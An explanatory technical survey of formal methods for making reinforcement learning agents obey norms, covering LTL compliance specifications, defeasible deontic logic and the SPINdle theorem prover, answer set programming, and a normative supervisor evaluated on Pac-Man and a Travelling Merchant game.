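The engineers then pair every state of the agent's environment with every state of the automaton. Each combined state records where the agent is and whatever in its history matters to the formula, which supplies the memory that an ordinary Markov decision process lacks. A learning algorithm then looks for the policy with the highest probability of producing a run that satisfies the formula. If one policy keeps the merchant out of danger in 90% of runs and another in 60%, the algorithm chooses the first, regardless of what the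 merchant does in the runs that fail. A related technique, shielding, blocks actions that are too likely to break the formula.

Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gives several reasons why these methods are attractive for norms. Most of the methods come with a proof that the agent satisfies the formula with the greatest possible probability. The formula is also a readable statement of what the agent must do, and nobody has to invent an ethical reward by hand. The field is still active, and *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025) cites two methods from the same year for training agents on LTL formulas.

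### Duties with deadlines

To apply these methods to a norm, a designer needs a compliance specification, a formula that is true of a run exactly when the agent obeyed the norm. Neufeld and colleagues (2024) give one for each of three kinds of obligation. Here b is the condition that triggers the duty, a is what the agent must bring about or keep true, and d is the deadline.

| Kind of obligation | What the agent must do | Compliance specification |
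|---|---|---|
| Punctual | Make a true whenever b is true | □(b → a) |
| Maintenance | Once b is true, keep a true until d | □(b → (d R a)) |
| Achievement | Once b is true, make a true at least once before d | □(b → (a R ¬d)) |

A driver's duty to stop at a red light is punctual. A merchant's duty to stay out of danger from the time it picks up ore until it reaches the market is a maintenance obligation, written □(ore → (market R ¬danger)).

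In one of the group's own examples, an achievement obligation requires the merchant, starting from home, to reach the market before sundown. Its specification is □(home → (market R ¬sundown)). In the run above, the merchant arrives at moment 4. It complies if the sun sets at moment 5, but violates the norm if the sun sets at moment 3 or 4, because the sun must still be up when it arrives. If the sun never sets, the merchant complies even if it never goes to the market. Compliance with an achievement obligation therefore guarantees the achievement only if the deadline is certain to arrive.

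Negating a compliance specification gives a violation specification, which is true of a run when the agent breaks the norm at some point. For a punctual obligation, the violation specification is ◇(b ∧ ¬a).

### How the fallback duty disappears

The pacifist merchant's two norms, to stay out of danger and to unload its goods if attacked there, have simple compliance specifications:

- □¬danger
- □((danger ∧ attack) → unload)

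Joining the two formulas with "and" to train the merchant on both leaves the duty to unload with no effect, because the conjunction is equivalent to □¬danger alone. If the merchant is never in danger, it is never both in danger and under attack, so any run that satisfies □¬danger automatically satisfies the second formula too.

The consequences are clearest on Neufeld's map, where the merchant can avoid only the second of the two dangerous cells.

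| What the merchant does | □¬danger | □((danger ∧ attack) → unload) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at home | True | True | True |
| Unloads in the first cell, avoids the second | False | True | False |
| Crosses both cells and unloads in each | False | True | False |
| Crosses both cells and fights in each | False | False | False |

The conjunction is false both for a merchant that does as well as a traveller can and for one that fights its way through. If the merchant is free to stay at home, staying there is the only way to satisfy the formula. In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues trained a merchant with penalties and gave it only the ban on danger, and it circled near its home until time ran out.

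Now suppose that the environment forces the merchant to keep moving towards the market. Every policy then satisfies the conjunction with probability zero, so an algorithm that maximises this probability ranks all policies equally, and the merchant has no reason to unload. If the ordinary reward breaks the tie, the merchant will fight, because by unloading it would lose the goods it could have sold. A milder form of the problem arises when danger is avoidable but the merchant is unlucky. Once the automaton has moved to "broken", nothing the merchant does can satisfy the formula, so the formula gives it no guidance when the fallback duty applies.

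In 2022, Neufeld and colleagues proved a general version of this result. They call a run fully compliant if the agent violates nothing, and weakly compliant if the agent obeys a fallback duty for every duty it violates. If a designer demands full compliance, removing the fallback from the norm base changes nothing. Demanding only weak compliance makes the primary duty redundant instead, provided that no other norm depends on that duty and the fallback has no fallback of its own. A merchant trained for weak compliance may therefore enter any number of dangerous cells as long as it unloads in each, and Smith, in Forrester's example, may commit any number of murders as long as he does so gently.

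Joining the two standards with "or" does not help, because every fully compliant run is also weakly compliant, so "full or weak compliance" just means weak compliance. Someone who knows the map could write a formula that allows danger only in the first cell and requires the merchant to unload there. That formula would produce the right behaviour, but only because whoever wrote it had already worked out which violation was unavoidable. It would be wrong on another map, even with the same norms.

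A single formula sorts runs into two classes, those that satisfy it and those that don't, but a duty with a fallback requires at least three ranks. The best runs contain no violation, the next best contain a violation with the fallback obeyed, and the worst contain a violation with the fallback ignored. Hansson's semantics provides such a ranking, and so can two formulas with separate penalties, which is how the group's later systems handle the problem. Even then, the system must count violations, because □¬danger is false once the merchant has crossed one dangerous cell and gives it no reason to avoid a second.

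### The dispute over a privacy law

Some logicians doubt that LTL can represent norms at all, whether or not they have fallbacks. The best-known argument comes from Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, which appeared at a conference on artificial intelligence and law in 2015. He invented a privacy act modelled on Australian law, with three provisions:

- Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
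- Destroying illegally collected personal information before looking at it is a defence against the charge of collecting it.
- Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

A company without a court order collects personal and medical information at the same time, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it gives the company a defence for collecting the personal information, but the company was never permitted to collect it, so its collection of medical information was illegal. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and all agreed.

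He then translates the act into LTL. A lasting prohibition on p becomes □¬p. Permission, which is ¬O¬p in standard deontic logic, becomes ◇p, because ¬□¬p is equivalent to ◇p. He also defines a compensation operator ⊗, where p ⊗ q is true if p always holds, or if p fails at some moment and q is true then or later. The company's run satisfies all four resulting formulas.

| Formula | Intended meaning | Why the company's run satisfies it |
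|---|---|---|
| ¬order → (¬personal ⊗ destroy) | Without an order, collecting personal information is forbidden, but destroying it makes amends | The company destroys the information afterwards |
| order → ◇personal | With an order, collecting personal information is permitted | There is no order |
| □¬personal → □¬medical | If collecting personal information is forbidden, so is collecting medical information | The company collects personal information, so the first part is false |
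| ◇personal → ◇medical | If collecting personal information is permitted, so is collecting medical information | The company collects both |

The translation therefore classifies an illegal act as compliant. In *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016) attribute this error to the translation rather than the logic. Being permitted to collect information is different from going on to collect it. The formula about forbidden collection has a similar error. It makes the ban on medical information depend on whether the company actually collects personal information, when it should depend on whether the company is permitted to.

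Their alternative describes the runs instead of the rules:

- Fully compliant: □(order ∨ (¬personal ∧ ¬medical))
- Weakly compliant: ◇(¬order ∧ personal) ∧ □((¬order ∧ personal) → ◇destroy) ∧ □(¬order → ¬medical)
- In violation: ◇(¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬◇destroy)))

Every run satisfies exactly one of these formulas. The company's run satisfies the last, because at one moment the company collects medical information without an order. Alechina and colleagues add that a realistic version would set a time limit for destroying the information and require that nobody read it first.

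Governatori anticipated this reply. He concedes that only one translation fails and that someone could sort all the possible runs into legal and illegal ones and write formulas to match. But he considers this useless, because people would have to do the legal reasoning before writing the formulas, and checking a system against formulas derived from its own runs could never reveal a violation.

His objection about legal reasoning has some force. The formulas of Alechina and colleagues omit the link between the two permissions and make both kinds of collection depend on a court order. If the legislature also permitted people to collect personal information with the subject's consent, the act would automatically extend that permission to medical information, but someone would have to work out that consequence and rewrite the formulas. The objection about checking is weaker. The formulas follow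 from the act, not from any company's conduct, so a company that nobody has yet examined can fail to satisfy them.

Neufeld and colleagues proved in 2022 that every translation of "it is obligatory that" into LTL must fail, which Governatori's example doesn't establish. Suppose some LTL formula directly expressed "p is obligatory when q" and was true of exactly the runs that comply with the obligation. Its negation would express "p is not obligatory when q", which is a permission. Nobody can violate a permission, so every run complies with it, and the negation would be true of every run. On any run that complies with the obligation, the formula and its negation would then both be true, which is impossible.

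The proof depends on the requirement that truth and compliance coincide for permissions as well as obligations. It uses nothing specific to time, so it applies equally to any classical logic under the same requirement. It reflects the fact that a run records what happened, not what anyone was required to do. If a driver stops at every red light, □(red light → stop) is true whether or not the law required her to stop.

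The two sides are therefore answering different questions, as Neufeld also concludes. Governatori wants formulas that function as rules, from which further duties and permissions follow, and LTL doesn't provide them. Alechina and colleagues want formulas that separate lawful from unlawful behaviour, and they have such formulas for the privacy act. A later survey, *Norm Specification and Verification in Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2018), treats the violation of a norm as a condition on states, actions or patterns over time, which a suitable temporal logic can express. Norman, Kollingbaum and colleagues instead write norms with fallbacks and deadlines in a language of their own and use LTL only to check properties of the resulting system.

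The survey also distinguishes enforcing a norm by regimentation, which makes violations impossible, from enforcing it by sanctioning, which responds to violations after they happen. Training an agent to satisfy a compliance specification is an attempt at regimentation. If the training succeeds, a fallback duty is never triggered, and if it fails, the fallback has no means of taking effect.

The reply to Governatori does not remove this problem, because Alechina and colleagues need separate formulas for full and weak compliance, and their formulas include no ranking of the two. The ranking matters a great deal for a pacifist merchant or a gentle murderer, who still does wrong after obeying the fallback, but little under the privacy act, where destroying the information gives the company a complete defence.

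### Deriving the formulas from a norm base

Governatori's complaint that people must do the legal reasoning first is partly answered by an algorithm that Neufeld and colleagues published in 2022. It takes a norm base written in defeasible deontic logic and produces an LTL formula in three steps:

1. List every possible combination of labels.
2. For each combination, use a theorem prover to work out which obligations apply and whether they are met.
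3. For each combination with an unmet obligation, add a clause that it must never occur.

Neufeld illustrates this with a rule that people should save electricity when a room is empty, and a constitutive norm that having the lights off counts as saving electricity. The two labels, "on" and "empty", give four combinations. Only the combination with both labels present violates the rule, so the algorithm returns □¬(on ∧ empty).

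The theorem prover resolves exceptions, priorities and constitutive norms before any LTL is written, so the algorithm can handle all three even though LTL has no exceptions of its own. For norms about states, the paper includes a proof that the output is a correct compliance specification. The printed formula needs a small correction, because it lists only the labels that are true in a bad combination and should also list the false ones. For example, under a rule that an occupied room must be lit, the bad combination is "occupied" without "lit", but the printed formula would ban all occupied rooms.

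The number of combinations doubles with each added label. The Merchant game has 29 labels, which allow more than 500 million combinations, although a designer can leave out labels that the norms don't use. The algorithm needs to run only once before training, and again whenever the norms change.

Actions cause a different difficulty, because the labels describe only states. A duty to stop at a red light would make every state with a red light look like a violation, since no label records that the driver is stopping. A second procedure therefore replaces each action with the change it causes, so felling a tree becomes "at a tree now, at wood next". But the merchant can cause the same change by walking from a tree to a neighbouring cell where wood already lies, so a ban on felling would forbid that walk too. The group later solved this by letting its formulas mention actions directly. The difficulty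 with actions therefore came from the choice of labels, unlike the loss of the fallback duty, which comes from using a single formula.

The 2022 paper compares the algorithm's formulas with the group's normative supervisor, a module that uses a theorem prover during the game to filter out forbidden actions. The "environmentally friendly" merchant may not pick up wood when it already has some. Under this restriction, the merchant following the best route that satisfied the formula took the same route as the supervised merchant. Both still felled trees and left the wood behind, because felling alone earned a small reward. When the researchers added a norm that felling also counts as deforestation, both stopped, and their routes matched again. But the formulas don't mention deforestation or the environment, so someone who reads only the formulas can't tell why the restrictions exist.

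The results diverged under the pacifist norms. The algorithm produced several clauses that together amount to □¬danger, which confines the merchant to the area around its home. Removing the ban on danger to obtain weak compliance made the best route lead through both dangerous areas. Even a merchant that enters danger empty-handed violates the new formula, because the formula describes unloading as a change from carrying goods to carrying none. The supervised merchant behaved as intended, giving up its goods in the unavoidable dangerous area and taking the safe road around the other.

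The researchers ran the supervisor but trained no agent on the formulas, because the shielding software they wanted to use was still under development. Instead, they picked the best permitted routes by hand, on one small map without chance events. The comparison therefore shows which routes the formulas allow, but not how well an agent would learn them. The case against a single formula does not depend on this comparison, because the equivalence with □¬danger holds on every map.

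## Defeasible deontic logic: rules, exceptions and priorities

The algorithm that translates a norm base into LTL uses a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic to do the legal reasoning. Conclusions in this logic are provisional, because a new fact can make an exception or a stronger rule apply. The Vienna group chose this logic for the normative supervisor because it can handle exceptions, conflicts and violations and is still quick to compute.

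### Facts, rules and priorities

A defeasible theory has four parts:

- Facts describe the present situation. Each fact is a literal, meaning a simple statement such as "the light is red" or the negation of one.
- Constitutive rules derive further facts.
- Regulative rules derive obligations and, in some versions of the logic, permissions.
- The superiority relation is a list of pairs of rules. The first rule in each pair wins if the two clash.

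The rules and the superiority relation represent the norm base and stay the same while the facts change from moment to moment. A rule has zero or more conditions and is one of three kinds.

| Kind of rule | Symbol | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | → | The conclusion always follows from the conditions | Opening file X counts as violating patient privacy |
| Defeasible | ⇒ | The conclusion follows unless a contrary rule blocks it | Drivers must not make a U-turn at traffic lights |
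| Defeater | ⇝ | The rule blocks a contrary conclusion but supports none of its own | A "U-turn permitted" sign lifts the ban |

A defeater has no effect on a strict rule. If the ban on U-turns were strict, U-turns would remain forbidden under the sign.

### Proving a duty in three steps

A proof in this logic resembles a debate. To establish that q is obligatory:

1. Find a rule that makes q obligatory and whose conditions all hold.
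2. List every rule that supports the opposite, whether it makes ¬q obligatory, permits ¬q or is a defeater in favour of ¬q.
3. Rebut each rule on the list, by showing either that one of its conditions fails or that an applicable rule for q is superior to it.

Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012) note in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* that the superior rule in step 3 need not be the rule from step 1, so several rules can defend a duty as a team. But ten rules for q cannot rebut a single rule against it unless one of the ten is superior to that rule.

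If the proof fails, q is not obligatory, but showing that q is forbidden requires a separate proof. Suppose one rule forbids vehicles to enter a park and another requires them to enter in an emergency. If neither rule is superior, each blocks the other, and an ambulance driver is neither forbidden nor obliged to enter. Such a conflict therefore produces no conclusion, whereas in standard deontic logic without axiom D it makes everything obligatory.

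### A worked example

An Australian statute, the National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009, forbids people to engage in credit activities without a licence, on pain of a civil penalty of 2,000 penalty units. Governatori and colleagues represent this with two rules and a priority, which in slightly simplified notation are:

- r₁: ⇒ O(¬credit ⊗ penalty)
- r₂: licence ⇒ P(credit)
- r₂ > r₁

The first rule has no conditions, so it always applies. It forbids credit activity, and the part after ⊗ adds a duty to pay the penalty if someone violates the ban. The second rule is a permission, and the last line makes it superior to the first.

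Suppose a company has a licence and lends money. To prove that the ban is in force, we start from r₁. The proof fails because the condition of the only opposing rule, r₂, holds and no rule for the ban is superior to r₂, so there is no ban. To prove that lending is explicitly permitted, we start from r₂. This proof succeeds because the only opposing rule is r₁, and r₂ is superior to it.

If the company has no licence, r₂ does not apply and the ban holds. If the company lends anyway, the theory contains both the obligation not to lend and the fact that the company lends. This is a violation, not a contradiction, in this logic as in standard deontic logic.

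| Situation | Ban in force? | Explicit permission? | Duty to pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence, lends | No | Yes | No |
| No licence, lends | Yes | No | Yes |
| No licence, does not lend | Yes | No | No |
| Licence, lends, but the norm base lacks the priority r₂ > r₁ | No | No | No |

In the last row, the permission and the ban block each other. The company breaks no rule, but it has no explicit permission either, which matters if another rule has that permission as a condition.

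The definition counts a duty as violated unless its fulfilment is among the facts. In the third row, if nobody records that the unlicensed company does not lend, the logic derives a duty to pay the penalty even if the company complied.

### Chains of compensation

Governatori and Rotolo (2006), in *Logic of Violations*, introduced the operator ⊗ to join a duty to its fallback. O(b ⊗ c) means that b is obligatory and that, if b is violated, c becomes obligatory and compensates for the violation. A chain can continue, with a further duty in case c is violated too. The basic step combines two norms into one:

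- A ⇒ O(b)
- A, ¬b ⇒ O(c)
- therefore A ⇒ O(b ⊗ c)

An ordinary "or" would lose the preference for b over c, because in classical logic "b, or if not b then c" is equivalent to "b or c".

Governatori and Rotolo describe a contrary-to-duty obligation as a special kind of exception, because it offers a second, less ideal way to comply. Unlike an ordinary exception, it does not cancel the primary duty.

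The choice between a chain and separate rules affects who counts as compliant. Suppose a customer must pay an invoice within seven days, failing that pay 5% interest, and failing that pay 10%. She pays late, with 10% interest. She has violated two rules if the contract consists of three separate rules, but if it is a single chain, she has complied, though in the least preferred way. Governatori and colleagues consider the chain the correct legal reading.

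That reading suits fallbacks that make up for a violation, which Neufeld calls compensatory, but not "sub-ideal" ones like the duty to murder gently. The Vienna group uses a version of the logic without chains, and its norm bases express a fallback as a separate rule. The operator may also be less novel than it looks, because Lang (2020) showed in *A Reduction in Violation Logic* that a substantial part of its logic translates into classical modal logic.

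### Chisholm's sentences

With g for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells his neighbours", Chisholm's example becomes three rules and the fact ¬g:

- c₁: ⇒ O(g)
- c₂: g ⇒ O(t)
- c₃: ¬g ⇒ O(¬t)

No rule conflicts with c₁, so Jones ought to go. Because he stays at home, c₃ applies and c₂, the only rule that conflicts with it, does not. He therefore ought not to tell his neighbours that he is coming. The duty to tell them does not follow, since only c₂ could support it. The conclusions are consistent without any priority between the rules, and they include the duty to go, which Jones has violated.

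Other defeasible systems drop that duty. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) accepts a duty only if it is consistent with the facts. In a similar example, a manager ought to review a budget. If the manager has not reviewed it, the duty to review it disappears and the duty not to submit it for approval remains.

The result for Jones depends on how we translate the second sentence. Conditions can include obligations as well as facts, so c₂ could instead be Og ⇒ O(t), meaning that if Jones ought to go, he ought to tell them. This version allows deontic detachment, whereas the original c₂ allows only factual detachment. With the new version, c₂ and c₃ both apply and block each other, so Jones has no duty either way about telling. Making c₃ superior restores the duty not to tell, and making c₂ superior gives him the duty to tell. The logic does not settle the old dispute about detachment,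 so whoever writes the norm base makes the choice.

The logic avoids some other paradoxes because it cannot express them. The pragmatic oddity cannot arise because O applies only to literals, so two duties never combine into a duty to do both. Gentle murder causes no contradiction because the logic has no inheritance rule. For the same reason, a ban on killing does not cover strangling unless the author adds a rule to that effect. Neufeld and colleagues add such a rule for Pac-Man, which derives a ban on moving north from the ban on eating ghosts whenever moving north would count as eating one.

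### Two kinds of permission

An act is weakly permitted in this logic if the attempt to prove it forbidden fails. A strong permission needs its own rule, and an obligation can't replace it, as the U-turn example shows. Suppose the exception is written as a duty to make a U-turn wherever there is a sign. If neither rule has priority, this duty and the ban on U-turns block each other, so the U-turn is only weakly permitted. Giving the exception priority would require every driver who reaches the sign to make a U-turn.

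Governatori and colleagues offer two remedies: a permissive rule like r₂ in the credit example, and a defeater, which the Vienna group uses. Neither creates a duty to turn. Permissive rules for opposite acts do not conflict, so a driver can have explicit permission both to make a U-turn and to refrain. A strong permission always implies a weak one, but even an obligation does not imply a strong permission, because only an explicitly permissive norm can produce one.

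### Linear time and SPINdle

Governatori and colleagues proved that an algorithm can compute all the defeasible conclusions of a theory in time linear in the theory's size, measured as the number of rules plus the number of literal occurrences.

The algorithm repeatedly simplifies the theory instead of searching for proofs one by one. When a condition holds, the algorithm deletes it from every rule that contains it, and when a condition fails, it deletes the whole rule. Once a rule has no conditions left and every opposing rule has been deleted or overridden by a superior rule, the algorithm records the conclusion and uses it to simplify the remaining rules. Each step permanently removes something from the theory, so the total work grows no faster than the number of symbols in the original theory.

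SPINdle, an open-source theorem prover written in Java, implements the logic. Lam and Governatori, in *The making of SPINdle*, report that it can handle theories with more than a million rules. Neufeld gives more modest figures of thousands of rules in under three seconds and up to 10,000 rules in less than 50 MB of memory. Either is ample for the Vienna games, since the theories for vegan Pac-Man rarely exceeded 50 rules and SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average to draw its conclusions. It also logs which rules were applicable, discarded or defeated, so a person can trace a conclusion back to particular norms.

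### Violations as costs

In *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, Christian Hatschka, Agata Ciabattoni and Thomas Eiter (2023) replace this kind of proof with a search for the outcome with the lowest penalty. In answer set programming (ASP), a programmer describes a problem with rules, and a solver finds the answer sets, which are roughly the smallest sets of statements that satisfy the rules. A weak constraint is a condition that an answer set may violate for a penalty, which has a weight and a level. The solver first minimises the total weight at the highest level and uses lower levels only to break ties.

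For each action, the solver tries both possibilities for whether it is obligatory, whether it is forbidden and whether the agent does it. Fixed rules exclude any answer set in which an action is both obligatory and forbidden, obligatory but not done, or forbidden but done. Each norm is a weak constraint that adds a penalty if the corresponding duty is missing. Every duty also adds a penalty of one at the lowest priority level, which stops the solver from adding duties that no norm requires.

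Plato's dilemma shows how the costs work. A woman has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but her child needs to go to hospital, and she can't do both. The norm about the child is at level 3 and the norm about dinner at level 2.

| Duty in the answer set | Cost at level 3 | Cost at level 2 | Cost at level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help the child | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Meet the friend | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 0 |

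The answer set in the first row is optimal because it has no penalty at level 3. The duty to meet the friend is not in this answer set and is counted only as a penalty, because the fixed rules do not allow an obligation that the agent fails to meet.

In Ross's paradox, the program yields a duty to post the letter and no duty to burn it. In one of its two answer sets, however, the agent both posts and burns the letter, unless the programmer adds a constraint that nobody can do both. For the cottage regulations, the programmer must attach the seaside exception to both the ban on fences and the rule about white fences. Otherwise, a seaside owner with a lawful fence would have to paint it white. The chain O(¬fence ⊗ white) in defeasible deontic logic doesn't need the second exception, because lifting the ban also removes the fallback duty to have a white fence.

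The three researchers list Chisholm's paradox but do not work through it. If Jones stays at home, their templates give only the duty not to tell. The duty to go disappears in the same way as the promise about dinner, so one has to look at the costs to see what Jones did wrong.

ASP is better at adding up reasons than defeasible deontic logic, which only compares rules in pairs. In ASP, three minor duties with a weight of 1 each can together equal one duty with a weight of 3. ASP can also express a duty to do one thing or another, such as bringing dessert or salad, by imposing a penalty only if neither is obligatory.

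The researchers also tried their engine in place of SPINdle in the Pac-Man supervisor. Over 1,000 vegan games, Pac-Man ate 31 ghosts with ASP and 43 with SPINdle, a difference that could be due to chance. The average running time fell from 10.1 to 6.7 seconds. In the vegetarian games, they report 0.001 forbidden ghosts a game with ASP and 0.01 with SPINdle. But the SPINdle figures match those of a preliminary run of 100 games with a less trained agent. In 1,000 games with SPINdle and a better-trained agent, Neufeld and colleagues recorded no forbidden ghosts. The evidence therefore favours ASP on speed but not on compliance.

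### What the author of the norm base must supply

Both engines need someone to decide which norms matter more. In ASP, every norm has a weight and a level, which makes any two norms comparable even if nobody has a view about how they compare. In defeasible deontic logic, the author can leave two rules unranked, but if they clash, neither conclusion follows. Drawing no conclusion is sensible when the law is unsettled, but dangerous when the author has overlooked a conflict, because the agent is then free to do either thing.

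The superiority relation is also a list of pairs. If r₁ is superior to r₂ and r₂ to r₃, r₁ is not automatically superior to r₃, so whoever writes the rules must add that pair if r₁ and r₃ can clash. The pairs must not form a cycle, because the proof that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden depends on this.

The other main limitation is that the version of the logic in SPINdle is propositional, so it has no variables for stating a rule once for all cells of a maze or all patients in a hospital. For Pac-Man, Neufeld and colleagues need a separate literal for each character in each cell, which makes 660 for the 220 cells of the full maze. They keep the theory small by regenerating the constitutive rules whenever the positions change.

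The rules can't refer to earlier moments either. A norm that depends on whether Pac-Man has already eaten a ghost works only if another part of the program records the event and adds it to the facts at every later step. In ASP, elaborate norm bases lead to large programs. A duty such as keeping a child dry is also hard to encode, because the agent must not only avoid wetting the child but may also have to keep the child indoors when rain is coming.

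## The normative supervisor: filtering actions with a theorem prover

A theorem prover can derive which duties apply in a situation, but it can't make an agent follow them. In 2021, Neufeld and colleagues introduced the normative supervisor, a module that runs the theorem prover SPINdle before every move and withholds the actions that would break a norm. Neufeld and colleagues tested it over thousands of games of Pac-Man in a longer 2022 paper.

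The designer attaches the supervisor to a trained agent without changing its Q-values. The agent still takes the action with the highest Q-value, but it chooses only among the compliant actions or, if there are none, among the actions that score as least bad. Because the norms are separate from the policy, the designer can change them without retraining the agent.

### One move, step by step

Suppose Pac-Man stands at column 2, row 3 of the maze, with open cells on all sides. The blue ghost is scared and stands two cells to the north, at column 2, row 5. The orange ghost is far away, and the only norm is the vegan ban on eating ghosts. The decision then goes as follows:

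1. The agent passes the supervisor the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, which ghosts are scared, and which moves the walls allow. It leaves out the food pellets because no norm mentions them.
2. A translator turns this information into facts: pacman₂,₃, ghost₂,₅ and scared.
3. A second translator adds the norm base, which here contains the single rule ⇒ O(¬eat). It also generates the constitutive rules that fit the present positions. Moving north would put Pac-Man next to the ghost, so it generates the rule pacman₂,₃, ghost₂,₅ → northrange.
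4. A further rule says that moving north now counts as eating the ghost: scared, northrange, O(¬eat) ⇒ O(¬north).
5. SPINdle draws its conclusions, which include O(¬north).
6. The supervisor removes north from the list and returns south, east, west and stop.
7. The policy picks the action with the highest Q-value from these four.

If the Q-values were 310 for north, 240 for east and less for the other actions, the agent would go north without supervision. With supervision, it would go east because the supervisor would filter out north. The supervisor does this without access to the Q-values, and the agent then chooses among the remaining actions using a policy that has no access to the norms.

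The supervisor removes an action only if SPINdle derives a ban on that specific action, so the rule in step 4 concludes with a ban on moving north.

Neufeld and colleagues prove that the procedure returns either a set of compliant actions or nothing. The proof is relative to the norm base and covers only the next move. If the constitutive rules omit something that can happen in the game, the supervisor will approve an action that has a forbidden result.

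### When no action complies

Sometimes every action is forbidden, for example when two scared ghosts close in on Pac-Man in a corridor. The supervisor then scores each available action in a second procedure. It adds the action to the theory as if it were obligatory and runs SPINdle again, but this time it ignores the conclusions and reads SPINdle's log to see which rules were applied and which were defeated. Facts override defeasible rules, so any rule that forbids the assumed action appears as defeated, while a rule that requires it appears as applied. The score is:

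score = number of rules applied − number of rules defeated

The supervisor returns the action with the highest score. If several actions tie, it returns them all and the policy chooses among them. The researchers took the idea from the Mīmāṃsā school of Indian philosophy. Kumārila, a seventh-century Mīmāṃsā author, discussed conflicts among the commands of the Vedas and a principle of preferring the command that conflicts with the fewest others.

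The count ignores how serious a violation is. Suppose a self-driving car can avoid hitting a pedestrian only by crossing a solid line and sounding its horn in a quiet zone. Hitting the pedestrian breaks one norm and avoiding her breaks two, so hitting her gets the lower count. The count also ignores probability, so a move that is certain to eat a ghost scores the same as a move that might. It also depends on how the norms are divided into rules, since violating a duty written as two rules counts twice. Neufeld acknowledges in the 2023 dissertation that there is no general proof that this method picks the action with the fewest violations, because the result depends on how the constitutive norms are written.

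A designer can use the double counting to give a norm more weight. Neufeld added a second ban on eating blue ghosts to the vegan norm base, so eating a blue ghost broke two norms and eating an orange one broke one. Over 1,000 games, Pac-Man ate an average of 0.002 blue ghosts and 0.034 orange ghosts per game. He ate only two blue ghosts in total, both in a dead end where he had no alternative. The method works for two ghosts but would be clumsy for a long list of norms, and enough minor violations can still outweigh a serious one.

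The dissertation also describes a second version of the supervisor's reasoning. For each available action, it adds the fact that the agent takes that action, runs SPINdle and looks for duties that apply but remain unmet. If there are none, the action is compliant. If no action is compliant, the supervisor chooses the one with the fewest unmet duties, and Neufeld proves that this minimises the number of violations. At every move, this version runs the prover once for each available action, while the first version usually runs it only once.

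The second version also handles duties that the agent can fulfil in more than one way. Suppose a merchant under attack has a duty to negotiate, and two actions count as negotiating. The first version would need rules that turn this duty into duties to perform particular actions. Both actions would then become obligatory, and because the agent can do only one thing at a time, each duty would forbid the other action. In the second version, either action fulfils the duty. Neufeld therefore used the second version for the Travelling Merchant and kept the faster first version for Pac-Man.

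### "If Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so while standing still"

The supervisor also uses the scoring procedure to handle contrary-to-duty obligations, since these matter only when the agent is going to violate another norm anyway. To test this, Neufeld and colleagues added the fallback rule eat ⇒ O(stop) to the vegan ban.

The fallback also required adding constitutive rules that work in the opposite direction from the one in step 4. That rule derives a ban on moving north from a ban on eating. The new rules must let the supervisor reason from an assumed move to its result, so that assuming a move west leads to the conclusion that Pac-Man eats a ghost. As printed in the 2022 paper, they yield only a duty to eat the ghost, which would not trigger a fallback that depends on Pac-Man actually eating it. Neufeld's dissertation supplies the missing rule, which derives the fact of eating from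 the assumed duty to move.

The test case was a state that the supervisor had recorded during one of the vegan games. One scared ghost stood directly east of Pac-Man and the other just around a corner to the northwest. Pac-Man could go west, go east or stop, and any of the three might end in eating a ghost. Under the vegan ban alone, the three actions tied and the supervisor returned them all. With the fallback added, it returned only stop. Counting just the two norms, the scores are:

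| Assumed action | Ban on eating ghosts | Duty to stand still | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | Defeated | Defeated | −2 |
| East | Defeated | Defeated | −2 |
| Stop | Defeated | Applied | 0 |

The ban on eating remains in the theory and counts as broken in all three rows, so the supervisor writes a violation report even if Pac-Man stands still. A solution to Forrester's gentle murderer paradox must give this result.

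The researchers demonstrated this on that single state. They did not measure it over a series of games, because their usual figures for wins, scores and ghosts eaten would not record whether Pac-Man was standing still. The case therefore shows that the rules produce the intended recommendation, but not how often a supervised agent would obey the fallback in play.

### Results over 1,000 games

The 2022 experiments used two trained policies. The "hungry" agent could tell scared ghosts from dangerous ones and learned to hunt them for points. The "safe" agent could not tell them apart and learned to avoid all ghosts. Each agent trained for 250 games and then played 1,000 games under each norm base. These are the results for the hungry agent:

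| Norms in force | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts per game | Orange ghosts per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Vegan: eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 | 0.02 |
| Vegetarian: eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Vegetarian, plus a ban on entering known trouble spots when a ghost is near | 90.1% | 1,361 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Cautious: vegan, plus a ban on entering the cells with power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 | 0 |
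| Over-cautious: vegan, plus a ban on entering the regions around the power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 | 0 |
| All-or-nothing: vegan, but after eating one ghost Pac-Man may eat any | 91.4% | 1,232 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| Switch: vegan, but after eating one ghost Pac-Man may eat others of that colour | 90.6% | 1,216 | 0.025 | 0.043 |

Under the vegan norm, the number of ghosts eaten fell from about 1,740 to 43 in 1,000 games. The share of games won changed by only 0.2 percentage points, which is well within the range of chance. The average score fell by about 400 points, mostly because Pac-Man no longer earned 200 points for each ghost. The two vegetarian rows show that the supervisor can also enforce a narrower ban that still lets the agent eat the orange ghost.

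The vegan result is less impressive when compared with the safe agent's. With no norms in force, the safe agent ate only 0.067 ghosts per game, won 90.5% of its games and averaged 1,208 points. It did almost as well as the supervised hungry agent simply because its designers had not given it the information it needed to hunt. Adding the supervisor reduced the ghosts it ate to 0.02 per game. For a rule as simple as "leave the ghosts alone", then, a designer could get most of the benefit without any logic. The safe agent would not help with the vegetarian norm, however, because it avoids both ghosts and so misses the points that the norm lets it earn.

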